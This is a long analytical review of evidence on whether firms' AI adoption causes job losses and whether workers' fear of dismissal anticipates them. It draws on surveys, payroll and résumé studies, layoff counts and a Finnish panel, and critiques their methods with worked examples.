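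In a pilot at an American state's transport department, participants worried less about accuracy and privacy after using an AI system, but more about jobs and skills, according to *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026). Using the tool can show staff whether it works, but not what the department will do with it. The paper recommends that agencies spell out which uses are appropriate and where professional judgement still counts. It is mainly about skills and working practices, so the result is only loosely related to fear of dismissal.

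### Training and support

If fear comes from demands without matching support, training should reduce it. In Italy, trained workers felt somewhat safer than untrained ones, and in South Korea general personnel practices weakened the link between investment and insecurity. Neither study can show whether the support itself lowered the fear or whether employers who offer it are also less likely to dismiss people.

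Matias and Pinto surveyed 106 Portuguese professionals between November 2024 and March 2025, all in organisations that already used AI. More than half of the organisations had adopted it within the past year. People who were more insecure about AI reported lower job security, but the link was weaker among those who felt supported by their employer. Support had no comparable effect on career satisfaction. Matias and Pinto suggest that a caring employer can ease people's fear of losing their current job, but not their fear that their skills will be worthless in ten years. In answers to open questions, participants linked their anxiety to poor communication and too few chances to learn new skills.

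The distinction is plausible, but the measures of insecurity and job security overlap. On one scale, people reported whether they worried about their future in their industry because AI might replace employees. On the other, they reported whether they worried about having to leave their job because of AI sooner than they would like. The study may therefore show only that two measures of the same worry agree less closely among supported workers. The sample was also small and recruited through professional networks, LinkedIn and company contacts.

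### Works councils

In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which has legal rights to information and to a say in how the employer introduces new technology. A council that knows the employer's plans should reassure workers who fear AI because nobody tells them what it is for. If workers are afraid because the employer does intend to replace them, the council may be able to limit the cuts, for example through a written agreement.

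*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* covers only firms with a works council, but the councils' influence varied widely. In 2025, 53% of them took part in introducing new technologies and 35% in planning them. Councils and managers broadly agreed about jobs, and about a third of each expected a slight decline. Council members were more likely than managers to expect AI to intensify work and increase the monitoring of individuals, so they seem to have been more worried about new demands than about dismissals.

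Between 2024 and 2025, the share of managers who rated employees' acceptance of AI as high rose from 15% to 25%, and the share of council members who did so rose from 28% to 40%. In 2024, acceptance was higher where management involved the council and the staff. But involvement barely changed between the two years, so it can't account for the rise.

The share of council members who thought they had enough information from management to understand the firm's AI rose from 25% to 37%, and the share with enough training opportunities rose from 42% to 57%. The number of firms with a specific agreement on AI rose from 4 to 31. These changes are consistent with the idea that explaining AI to workers calms them, although the researchers credit employees' growing experience with AI and firms' habit of using the gains for things other than job cuts.

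Acceptance is an indirect measure of fear, especially because managers and council members reported it on the employees' behalf. Someone can accept a useful tool and still expect to lose their job to it. Managers who plan to cut staff also have good reason to keep the council out of the planning, so a council's involvement may be a sign that jobs were already safe.

### Studies that only model the steps

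Much of the psychological research tests explanations with mediation models. These estimate how strongly AI adoption is associated with an intermediate step, such as anxiety, and how strongly that step is associated with an outcome. The product of the two estimates is supposed to show how much of the effect passes through the intermediate step.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 487 employees at five Chinese companies in three rounds. Employees who reported more AI adoption felt that AI gave them more autonomy, which was associated with changing their jobs for the better. They were also more anxious about AI, which was associated with withdrawing from parts of their work. Where colleagues shared knowledge about AI, adoption was associated with more autonomy and less anxiety. Like Mao and Zhou's results, this suggests that one investment can both encourage and frighten the same staff.

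The study's design can't show that the firms' investment caused either reaction. Five companies can have at most five levels of AI investment at any one time, so most of the variation in measured adoption must come from colleagues in the same firm who saw its adoption differently or worked in different departments.

Mediation models can also produce convincing results when no step causes the next. Suppose an anxious temperament correlates at 0.5 with ratings of the firm's AI adoption, anxiety about AI, and job insecurity, and nothing else connects the three ratings. Any two of them will then correlate at 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). A standard model will estimate a path of 0.25 from adoption to anxiety and, after controlling for adoption, 0.20 from anxiety to insecurity. The estimated indirect effect will be 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, which would be statistically significant in a sample of 487.

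Most of the evidence that AI frightens people by overloading them or by sending an unspoken message rests on models of this sort. The explanations based on the firm's health and on planned replacement have been tested slightly better, because Caselli and colleagues could compare Italian firms that automated with and without known dismissals. But none of these studies asked workers which of the four conclusions they had drawn about their own employer, which would be the most direct way to compare the explanations.

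### Experiments on what workers hear

Armstrong and colleagues came closest to varying an employer's plans experimentally. In January 2024, they asked more than 9,000 workers in nine countries to imagine that their employer was giving them a new technology called Alpha. One randomly chosen group got only this information. Another learned that workers could give their views on how best to use Alpha, and another that they would earn a bonus if it made them more productive. Everyone then rated how Alpha would affect their job security, pay, autonomy, skills and productivity.

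The promise of a say in how to use Alpha had no significant effect. The promised bonus made people more positive, including about their job security. The researchers suggest that workers may have seen the bonus as a sign that the firm was financially healthy and unlikely to lay people off, which would support the idea that investment can reassure. They also consider that workers may have expected the bonus to improve their own performance and so make their jobs safer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no group learned that the firm was thriving without also being offered money.

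The bonus also had a very small effect. It accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in workers' average ratings, which implies a shift of around 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Every group heard that the employer was introducing Alpha, so the experiment tests the terms of an investment, not the investment itself. No group heard anything about staffing plans.

The survey found no effect from consultation, which is some evidence that giving workers a voice helps less than people hope. The result is less informative about works councils, because a hypothetical invitation to give one's views is much weaker than a legal right to be consulted. Amazon sponsored the survey, but the researchers designed it and analyzed the results independently.

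Other experiments have varied what workers learn about AI in general. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, a survey of Americans and Germans, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that scientific information about automation's likely effects on jobs reduced concerns, though the response depended on what people already believed. *Perceptions on AI in the Italian labor market*, a registered survey experiment, also gives workers information about AI and its use at work. It recruits them through a polling company, so it can't vary what their own employers tell them.

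Alarming information seems to have less effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which participants read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the later ones. They may have doubted the forecast. But a legal clerk could also believe that AI will soon be able to do the job and still feel safe, because the forecast doesn't cover whether the clerk's own firm intends to buy it.

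## What has happened to jobs where AI was adopted?

Workers at firms that adopted AI have so far rarely lost their jobs because of it. Where researchers have found employment falling, it fell mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and economists disagree about how much of that decline is due to AI. Only a few studies have data on which firms adopted AI. The rest compare occupations or count the layoffs that firms blame on AI.

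### American firms that recruited AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn résumés and job adverts to follow employment at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. In the May 2026 version, a firm counts as an adopter if it advertised at least one job for a "GenAI integrator", someone who would build generative AI into the firm's work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found possible adverts with a keyword search, then used a language model to classify which were for integrators. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had qualified. They made up 3.7% of the firms in the study but had about 16% of the jobs.

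Hosseini and Lichtinger compared how employment changed at firms that adopted AI and at other firms, a method called difference-in-differences. Junior employment followed the same path in both groups from 2015 to 2022. It fell at the adopters from the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than if it had followed the trend at other firms. Senior employment had grown faster at the adopters since 2015, with no break in that trend.

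Adopters may have had problems unrelated to AI, so the researchers compared junior and senior staff in the same firm and quarter to remove the effect of anything that hit the whole firm equally. The fall was again about 9%. They also measured employment before and after each firm's first integrator advert. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the advert and was 8% lower after eight quarters, with no significant difference between the groups in the two years before it. A problem that affected only junior staff could still distort these results, for example if adopters had hired more surplus graduates during the pandemic than other firms in their industry.

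Other details fit an AI explanation better. At adopting firms, junior employment fell by about 7% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones. These firms' adverts for junior jobs also became less likely to list tasks that AI can do, but their adverts for senior jobs did not.

The timing is harder to explain, because ChatGPT was only a few weeks old at the start of 2023 and few firms can have automated much by then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over. They can't test this with their data, and they point out that the fall may be temporary if firms overestimated what AI would soon be able to do.

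### Danish workplaces

In Denmark, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that employment, hiring and departures followed the same trends at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots as at those that did not, including among early-career workers. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering the same 11 occupations as Humlum and Vestergaard's earlier ChatGPT study, and linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and jobs. Workers who used chatbots had the same pay and hours as comparable workers who didn't. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

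The work itself did change. Among chatbot users at workplaces with an AI initiative, about 17% had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% of users at workplaces without one. About 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Chatbot users were also more likely to have moved into a new occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few moved to affect the average. Employees at these workplaces could have seen their colleagues' duties change for two years with no effect on the payroll, so they could worry about their jobs even without job losses.

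Strict employment law can't explain the result, because Danish firms can hire and fire about as cheaply as American ones. But the records stop in December 2024, and AI can now do far more office work.

The two studies may have different results partly because they define adoption differently. A Danish employer that encourages staff to use a chatbot has done much less than an American firm that recruits a specialist to rebuild its processes. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job adverts reveal which firms use AI.

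### Firms that spend money on AI

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked AI spending in Ramp's payment records to workforce records for 21,559 American firms. Firms that spent heavily on AI increased their headcount by about 10% over the two years after they started spending, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Firms that spent little had no significant change.

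According to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*, the heavy spenders on AI paid an average of $33.67 per employee per month in their first three months, and the light spenders $2.78. For a firm with 100 staff, the higher rate is about $40,000 a year, less than the cost of one typical office worker. Spending that amount probably didn't lead the firm to hire ten more people. More likely, firms that were already expanding spent more on both software and staff. Ramp's customers also lean towards technology firms, and Ramp makes its money from companies' spending, so it has some interest in good news about AI purchases.

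The 12% rise in entry-level jobs appears to conflict with the 9% fall that Hosseini and Lichtinger found. Both teams used workforce records from Revelio Labs, so the difference probably comes from which firms they counted as adopters. Firms that advertise for AI integrators are mostly large corporations, while firms of any size can buy an AI subscription.

In his earlier paper, *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens found the opposite pattern for freelancers. Payments to online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, fell from 0.66% of firms' spending in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. More than half of the firms that had used these marketplaces in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

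Stevens then compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with those that had relied on them least. By the third quarter of 2025, the share of spending going to freelance marketplaces had fallen by 15 percentage points more at the heavy users, and the share going to AI developers had risen by 0.8 points more. He estimates that the heavy users spent an extra three cents on AI for each dollar they stopped paying freelancers. For firms that had relied on freelancers somewhat less, he estimates 30 cents. Neither estimate is very secure, because dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents for the heavy users, not three, and his figures for AI spending leave out in-house costs.

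A bigger weakness is that Stevens identified heavy users by their spending in one quarter, the spring of 2022. A firm that happened to have a large freelance project at that moment would have spent less later even without ChatGPT. Stevens notes that heavy users' freelance spending had already fallen between late 2021 and early 2022, so some of the decline began too early for AI to have caused it.

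| Study | What counts as adopting AI | Whose work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertising for an AI integrator | Junior employees | About 9% lower after six quarters, relative to other firms |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Encouraging staff to use chatbots | Employees in 11 exposed occupations | No difference, including for early-career workers |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Paying for AI, about $34 per employee per month among heavy spenders | All employees, and entry-level employees | Up about 10% and 12% over two years |
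| Stevens | Paying OpenAI or Anthropic | Online freelancers | Spending fell most at firms that had relied on them most |

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most widely discussed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses ADP's payroll records for millions of American workers. These data don't include which employers use AI. In their August 2026 revision, which covers the period to June 2026, the researchers found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

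The 19% figure measures the gap in young workers' employment between exposed and less exposed occupations, which can be larger than the actual decline in exposed ones. For example, if both groups had 100 young workers in 2022 and the less exposed group had since grown to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89. That would be 21 fewer than the less exposed group, but only 11 fewer than in 2022.

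The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. It came mainly from reduced hiring. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rose where they mostly use it for help with their work. Employers adjusted the number of young workers rather than their base pay.

Humlum and Vestergaard separated employers that had adopted AI from those that had not. They found the same decline among early-career workers in exposed Danish occupations, but workplaces that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. If chatbots had been taking these jobs, the decline should have been steepest at those workplaces. This is strong evidence that something else caused much of the decline, at least in Denmark up to the end of 2024.

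### Interest rates, remote work and the authors' reply

Higher interest rates are one possible reason hiring fell in occupations exposed to AI. The Federal Reserve began to raise rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms tend to put off hiring when they can't borrow cheaply. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief by Stanford economists, cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the rate rises but before ChatGPT. The brief also mentions remote work, which makes beginners harder to train and so less valuable to hire. Many exposed jobs are office jobs that people can do from home.

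In reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for these influences. According to SIEPR, the fall among entry-level workers then becomes notable only in 2024. The gap also remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. These results remove most of the case that AI reduced hiring in 2022 and 2023, but they make the case for later years more convincing. By 2024, AI models were much better and far more firms used them. Interest rate rises in 2022 and 2023 are also a poor explanation for a gap that was still widening in June 2026.

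Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested this objection, and found no evidence that junior employment was more sensitive to unexpected changes in interest rates at adopting firms than elsewhere. But the decline they found in junior employment starts in early 2023, a year before the decline that remains in the payroll data after controls, so researchers who see an effect of AI still disagree about when it began.

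Education raises a more difficult objection, because the gap in the payroll data shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for it. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and recent graduates have struggled in general, with unemployment of 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. If they are struggling for other reasons, AI will appear to have harmed exposed occupations. But if AI is one of the reasons, controlling for education removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. It is hard to tell from the payroll data which is true.

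Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the divergence began before generative AI and that it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

Broader figures show little harm to employment. SIEPR reports that from 2022 to early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Hartley and colleagues found no significant effect on job postings or layoffs either. The Kiel Institute's *AI is transforming job profiles* (2026) reports that AI had little or no effect on total employment in Denmark, Portugal and Sweden between 2010 and 2023, though clerical work declined. Most of that period came before generative AI.

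### How a firm can shrink without dismissing anyone

Suppose a firm has 100 junior employees, and 30 of them resign or are promoted each year. Over 18 months, 45 leave their junior jobs. If the firm hires 45 replacements, it still has 100 junior employees, but if it hires only 36, it has 91. By hiring a fifth fewer people, the firm has cut its junior staff by 9% without laying anyone off. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a fall of the same size.

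In résumé data, junior staff at firms that adopted AI became less likely to leave than those elsewhere, so hiring must have dropped by more than the number of junior jobs did. This doesn't prove that the firms dismissed fewer people, because a résumé shows when someone left but not why, and people resign less when few employers are hiring.

National records also show an economy with little hiring and few layoffs. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that American employers made 5.4 million hires in September 2026, equal to 3.4% of all jobs, and 1.6 million layoffs, or 1%. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest level on record. Layoffs and benefit claims alone would suggest that AI had no effect on jobs.

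Most of the evidence on workers' fear of losing their jobs leaves out job applicants, who lose out when hiring slows. A firm's employees may be right to feel safe even while graduates are right to worry about being hired there. Slower hiring may also help explain why far more workers in the Boston Fed survey expected cuts in their industry than feared for their own jobs.

Attrition shrinks a workforce slowly, especially when workers are reluctant to leave their jobs, as they seem to be now. A firm that wants to cut a third of its claims handlers within a year will have to dismiss some of them.

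### Counting the layoffs that firms blame on AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 for which the employer named AI as the reason (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month over 42 months. American employers lay off around 1.6 million people a month for all reasons, so they attributed about one layoff in 320 to AI.

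The other count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find work. Its total since 2023 was 214,218 by the end of November 2026, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report. Without November, the total would be about 193,000, reasonably close to Goldman's.

Monthly counts of AI-related job cuts vary too much to measure what AI can do. Challenger counted a record 38,579 in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, the lowest of the year. In November it counted 20,992, or 28% of all cuts announced that month. AI accounted for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of the year, about a fifth of the 692,510 that employers announced. That total was down 41% from the same period a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

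A single company may explain most of the November jump. Blumenfeld reports that the consumer-goods manufacturer Procter & Gamble announced a plan to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. In the same month, consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts, and 15,790 cuts were in Ohio, the company's home state. CFi.CN reports that the reduction will come through automation, so Challenger probably classed it as AI-related. If so, most of the jobs in the November figure still exist and will disappear over four years, perhaps largely through retirement and resignation, though the employees already know about the plan.

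The employers who cite AI now include insurers and consumer-goods makers as well as technology companies, says Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Goldman's analysts wrote in August that the effects on hiring were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". But by late October, a Goldman memo described effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

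### Why the label is unreliable

Both totals are based on what employers say. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that Challenger's count does not independently measure what caused each cut, and employers have reasons to exaggerate. Experts interviewed for CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear* say that investors like to hear that AI is replacing staff, and that executives are under pressure to show a return on their AI spending. Over-hiring during the pandemic is a less flattering explanation, but SIEPR attributes some of these layoffs to it.

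Some firms cut staff to pay for AI. They may close one product team and give its budget to another that will use AI heavily, even though AI can't do the first team's work. Such layoffs should count in a study of whether employees lose their jobs because their firm invests in AI, but not in a study of what AI can automate. An employee can therefore be right to fear an AI budget even if the software is useless for their tasks.

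Employers can also understate the role of AI. The count leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that managers decide not to advertise, and teams that shrink as people leave. It would also leave out the freelancers whom Stevens's firms stopped paying. SIEPR cites human resources executives who see the effects of AI more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. Some firms probably also prefer not to mention AI, to avoid alarming the remaining staff.

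As of June 2026, Goldman estimated with its own model that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, roughly twice the monthly average of layoffs that firms attributed to AI. Although the first figure is a modelled effect on total employment and the second is a count of announced layoffs, the comparison gives some idea of how much a layoff count could miss.

AI investment also creates jobs. Goldman estimates that construction work linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the normal trend since 2022. But these jobs end when the buildings are finished, and they rarely go to the people whose jobs AI threatens. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that people displaced from work exposed to AI now take about five weeks longer to find a new job, with the worst effects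 among those aged 35 and over.

### Workers who say AI cost them a job

Asking workers directly gives a much larger number. In Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon describes a survey he commissioned from YouGov, which polled 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job due to AI since 2023. About 6% said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion.

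If 1.6 million layoffs are 1% of American jobs, then 3% is 4.8 million, or 23 times Goldman's count. Unannounced cuts at small firms must explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. Workers often can't know why they were chosen for dismissal, as Dixon acknowledges, and news coverage may lead them to blame AI. Careless answers also matter when an event is rare. The 3% represents about 38 people, so if 1% of respondents had reported a job loss by mistake, a third of the reported losses would be errors.

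The poll also has survivor bias, because YouGov left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still looking for another. Unemployment was only 4.1%, though, so even if a fifth of unemployed people had lost their jobs to AI, including them would raise the poll's figure by less than one point.

### What employers expect to do

Most American employers report that AI has not changed the size of their workforce. SIEPR cites Census Bureau data in which 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses. It also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in which 80% of executives said their AI investments had yet to change headcount or improve productivity.

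Executives expect AI to bring modest job cuts. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that those asked about six months before its May article thought AI would reduce headcount by 1.2% on average over the next three years and raise productivity by 2.25%. American employers hire the equivalent of 3.4% of their workforce every month, so they could cut headcount by 1.2% without dismissing anyone if they skipped about ten days of hiring in three years. The average may include a few firms with drastic plans, such as Procter & Gamble, and many with none.

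The mix of jobs may change more than the total number. CFO Brew describes a study in which finance chiefs expected to move away from routine clerical work towards skilled technical roles. Clerks at such firms have more reason to worry than the headcount forecast implies, unless their firm retrains them.

Goldman's economists expect displacement to remain small through 2027 and grow in later years. One of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers. He argues that automation eliminates few jobs while the economy is healthy and many more in a downturn, as happened with American clerks, secretaries and machine operators in past recessions. If he is right, several years of data from adopting firms in a healthy economy are a poor guide to what those firms will do in the next recession.

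In an experiment in Germany, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tested whether employers plan dismissals once they learn how much of their staff's work machines could do. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they asked tax advisers to estimate how much of the work in four tax occupations computers could do. They then showed a randomly chosen majority of the advisers the official estimates for some or all of these occupations. The official estimate was 100% for tax clerks and 62% for tax advisers.

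Most employers had guessed too low and raised their estimates, especially for clerks. They then expected higher revenue and profits and planned more training, but they didn't change their plans for hiring or dismissal. Job adverts, which the researchers checked separately, didn't change either. German tax firms had struggled to find clerks for years, so they had unusually good reason to keep the ones they had. Firms that were already regular users of AI planned fewer dismissals and fewer hires after seeing the figures.

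## Does the fear come before the job losses?

American workers put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20% on average, yet employers have so far blamed AI for only about one layoff in 320. The fear may have come before the job losses, or the workers may be wrong, and nobody can tell which until the losses come. Workers may also be reacting to something that has already happened, such as their employer's decision not to replace people who leave.

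### The records a test would need

To find out whether the fear comes before the job losses, researchers would need three kinds of data about the same firms. The first is the date each firm began investing in AI, which payments or job adverts show better than employees' memories. The second is a series of surveys, starting before that date, that ask the same workers whether they expect to lose their jobs. The third is a record of who later left each firm and why, because a frightened worker may resign before anyone decides to dismiss them.

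Studying hiring requires separate records. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of American employment flows, lists those missing from its data. A researcher would need a firm's vacancies and the number of people who started work there to show that it froze hiring, and its decision after each departure to show that it chose not to refill posts.

No study appears to have joined data on firms' AI spending, their headcounts and their workers' expectations of job loss. The Ramp study has dated AI payments and headcounts, but no data on employees' expectations. Makridis had repeated measures of workers' expectations from the Gallup Panel, but couldn't identify their employers. Schulz's study in the Journal of Management Studies joined firms' AI adoption to employees' reviews, but measured job satisfaction, not fear of job loss.

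### Two firms on one timeline

Two hypothetical firms have 100 employees each. In a normal quarter, each firm dismisses one person, loses four who leave by choice, and hires five replacements. Each therefore dismisses four people a year, and employees accurately put their risk of dismissal over the next 12 months at 4% on average. Firm A starts paying for AI in quarter 1, while Firm B never buys any. The table shows three ways Firm A's employees could come to put their risk at 12%.

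| Why the fear rose | Firm A, which buys AI in quarter 1 | Firm B, which buys none |
|---|---|---|
| Employees foresaw layoffs | Fear rises to 12% in quarter 2. Hiring stays at five. Layoffs rise to five in quarters 4 and 5, then return to one. | Nothing changes. |
| Employees reacted to a hiring freeze | Hiring falls to one in quarter 2. Fear rises to 12% in quarter 3. Layoffs stay at one. | Nothing changes. |
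| Employees reacted to the news | Fear rises to 12% in quarter 2, after reports of AI layoffs elsewhere. Hiring and layoffs don't change. | Fear rises to 12% in quarter 2. Hiring and layoffs don't change. |

A researcher who surveyed Firm A once, after the rise, would get 12% in all three cases and would need the firm's later records to tell them apart. If employees foresaw the layoffs, they were right, because Firm A dismisses 1 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 12 people in the four quarters after their answers changed. If they reacted to the freeze, they overestimated their risk threefold, because the firm still dismisses only four people a year. Their workplace had changed, though, because with one hire a quarter instead of five, the firm shrinks by four people every quarter.

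Comparing Firm A with Firm B shows whether the news caused the eight-point rise. From Firm A alone, a researcher might attribute the whole rise to the AI purchase. Subtracting Firm B's change gives (12 − 4) − (4 − 4) = 8 points if the cause was inside Firm A, but (12 − 4) − (12 − 4) = 0 if employees at both firms were reacting to the same headlines.

Individual answers would add another check. An average of 12% could mean that 30 people at Firm A now put their risk at about 31% while the other 70 still say 4%. If those 30 had noticed something real about their own jobs, most of the later layoffs should fall on them. If the layoffs are spread evenly across the firm, employees sensed that cuts were coming but not who would lose their jobs.

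Real firms will fit the table less neatly. A firm may freeze hiring and dismiss people a year later, with fear rising in between. Headlines may also frighten Firm A's staff more than Firm B's because Firm A has just bought AI, even if it has no plans to cut anyone. And surveys may be too far apart to show the order of events. Gallup asks its question about technology every August, so a hiring freeze in the autumn and a rise in fear the following spring would both fall between the same two polls.

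### Following fearful workers in Finland

Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) come closest to testing whether the fear comes before the job losses. In *AI and Worker Well-Being*, they linked a national survey of Finnish employees to official records of what happened to them afterwards. In 2018, 7.9% of respondents thought that technology might soon replace their contribution at work. The researchers checked whether these people were more likely than others to change occupation, return to education or leave employment in each year from 2019 to 2023, holding constant their job, education and industry, and how often they had made the same kind of move between 2010 and 2017.

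The fearful workers' careers went much like everyone else's, except for unemployment in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. That difference is weak evidence on whether the fear was justified, because three outcomes over five years make 15 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one statistically significant difference at the usual threshold.

The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, however. Only about 300 of the 3,781 people who answered the question were fearful. If 3% of comparable workers lose their jobs in a given year, nine of the 300 would lose theirs on average, but chance alone could produce anything from about four to 14. The study could therefore miss a risk that was 50% higher among fearful workers. The unemployment measure also counted people who left the labour force, which would include some who had retired.

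Bryson and colleagues don't know when employers adopted AI, but the 2023 survey asked whether the workplace used it. Among people who worked with AI themselves, 15.5% saw a threat of replacement, compared with 13.0% of those who didn't use AI but whose workplace did, and 5.4% of those whose workplace didn't use it. This looks like evidence that an employer's use of AI makes even staff who don't work with it fear being replaced.

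The overall trend makes it doubtful that AI caused the extra fear. About 9% of employees used AI, 19% worked alongside it and 71% had none at their workplace, and the three groups' rates of fear average out to 7.8%. In 2018, when far fewer Finnish workplaces can have had AI, the figure was 7.9%. If AI had caused the extra fear, and everyone would otherwise have been at 5.4%, the 2018 figure should have been well below 7.8%. More likely, many people in the workplaces that adopted AI were already more fearful than others. Fear may also have fallen in other workplaces for unrelated reasons. Statistics Finland moved from face-to-face interviews to an online questionnaire between the two surveys, so even the flat trend isn't certain.

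### Job adverts and unemployment since ChatGPT

Hartley and colleagues had no data on individual firms either, so they compared occupations. They took a score for how far language models could speed up the tasks in each of 85 occupational groups, then tested whether the more exposed groups fared worse after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The method is a difference-in-differences with degrees of exposure in place of two groups:

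outcome = occupation + month + β × (dose × after) + error

The occupation term removes lasting differences between occupations, and the month term removes anything that affected all occupations at once, such as a recession. Dose is the occupation's exposure. After is 1 from December 2022 onwards and 0 before. β, the estimate of interest, is how much more the outcome changed in an occupation with a higher dose.

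An exposure score has no natural unit, so the researchers converted it into predicted AI adoption. In their survey, the share of workers using AI was about 3.4 percentage points higher in occupations that scored 0.1 higher on the exposure scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The main test uses each occupation's predicted adoption instead of its actual adoption, because struggling employers may push their staff to use AI.

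The outcome data came from two sources. Lightcast, a company that collects online job adverts, supplied the number posted from February 2021 to February 2025. The Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey that interviews the same people in consecutive months, showed how many employed people became unemployed or left the labour force, up to November 2025.

For every ten points of predicted adoption, postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations (standard error 2.7). For example, if two occupations with predicted adoption of 40% and 30% each had 1,000 adverts before ChatGPT and now have 900 and 925, postings in the first have fallen by 2.7% relative to the second. The monthly share of workers who became unemployed rose by 0.14 percentage points (standard error 0.12), and the share who left the labour force rose by 0.03 points (standard error 0.07). None of these estimates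 differs statistically from zero.

Hartley and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways. The table gives the results, with standard errors in brackets.

| Version | Change in postings | Change in monthly moves into unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | −2.7% (2.7) | +0.14 points (0.12) |
| Occupations with at least 10 survey respondents, instead of 20 | −1.4% (2.6) | +0.09 points (0.13) |
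| Occupations with at least 30 survey respondents | −2.1% (2.5) | +0.13 points (0.11) |
| Anthropic's exposure score | −11% (3.9) | +0.24 points (0.24) |
| Most exposed quarter of occupations against the least exposed quarter | −4.5% (3.6) | +0.20 points (0.19) |

The first four rows give estimates per ten points of predicted adoption, and the last compares two groups directly. All five point towards fewer adverts and more unemployment, but they use the same data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five separate studies would be.

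### An exposure score that changes the answer

With Anthropic's exposure score, postings fall 11% for every ten points of predicted adoption, a result significant at the 1% level. The null result for unemployment holds under this alternative measure, but the one for postings does not. The paper acknowledges this in its results section, but its introduction and conclusion describe the null results as holding.

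Hartley and colleagues have a reason to discount the 11%. Anthropic based its score largely on how people use AI, whereas the main score depends only on an occupation's tasks. If AI use has spread fastest where employers were already cutting labour costs, Anthropic's score will partly identify occupations where jobs were at risk anyway.

That objection is fair, but the main score has a weakness that biases the estimate in the other direction. Some occupations will score high even though their workers use little AI. Errors like these generally pull an estimate towards zero, so the true effect on postings could lie between the two estimates, and the data don't show which is closer.

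### How tight the bounds are

Hartley and colleagues say their estimates are precise enough to rule out anything close to large-scale displacement. For job postings, the 95% range runs from a fall of 8% to a rise of about 3% per ten points of predicted adoption. For moves into unemployment, it runs from a fall of 0.10 points to a rise of 0.37 points.

A rise of 0.37 points sounds tiny, but only about 1.1% of workers become unemployed in a given month. The upper limit is therefore a third of the normal rate, and would raise it to about 1.5%. If every worker faced the same risk each month, the chance of becoming unemployed at least once in two years would rise from

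1 − (1 − 0.011)²⁴ ≈ 23%

to about 30%. The central estimate of 0.14 points would raise it to about 26%. Real risk is concentrated among certain workers, so these figures are too high as forecasts, but they show the scale of what the estimates allow.

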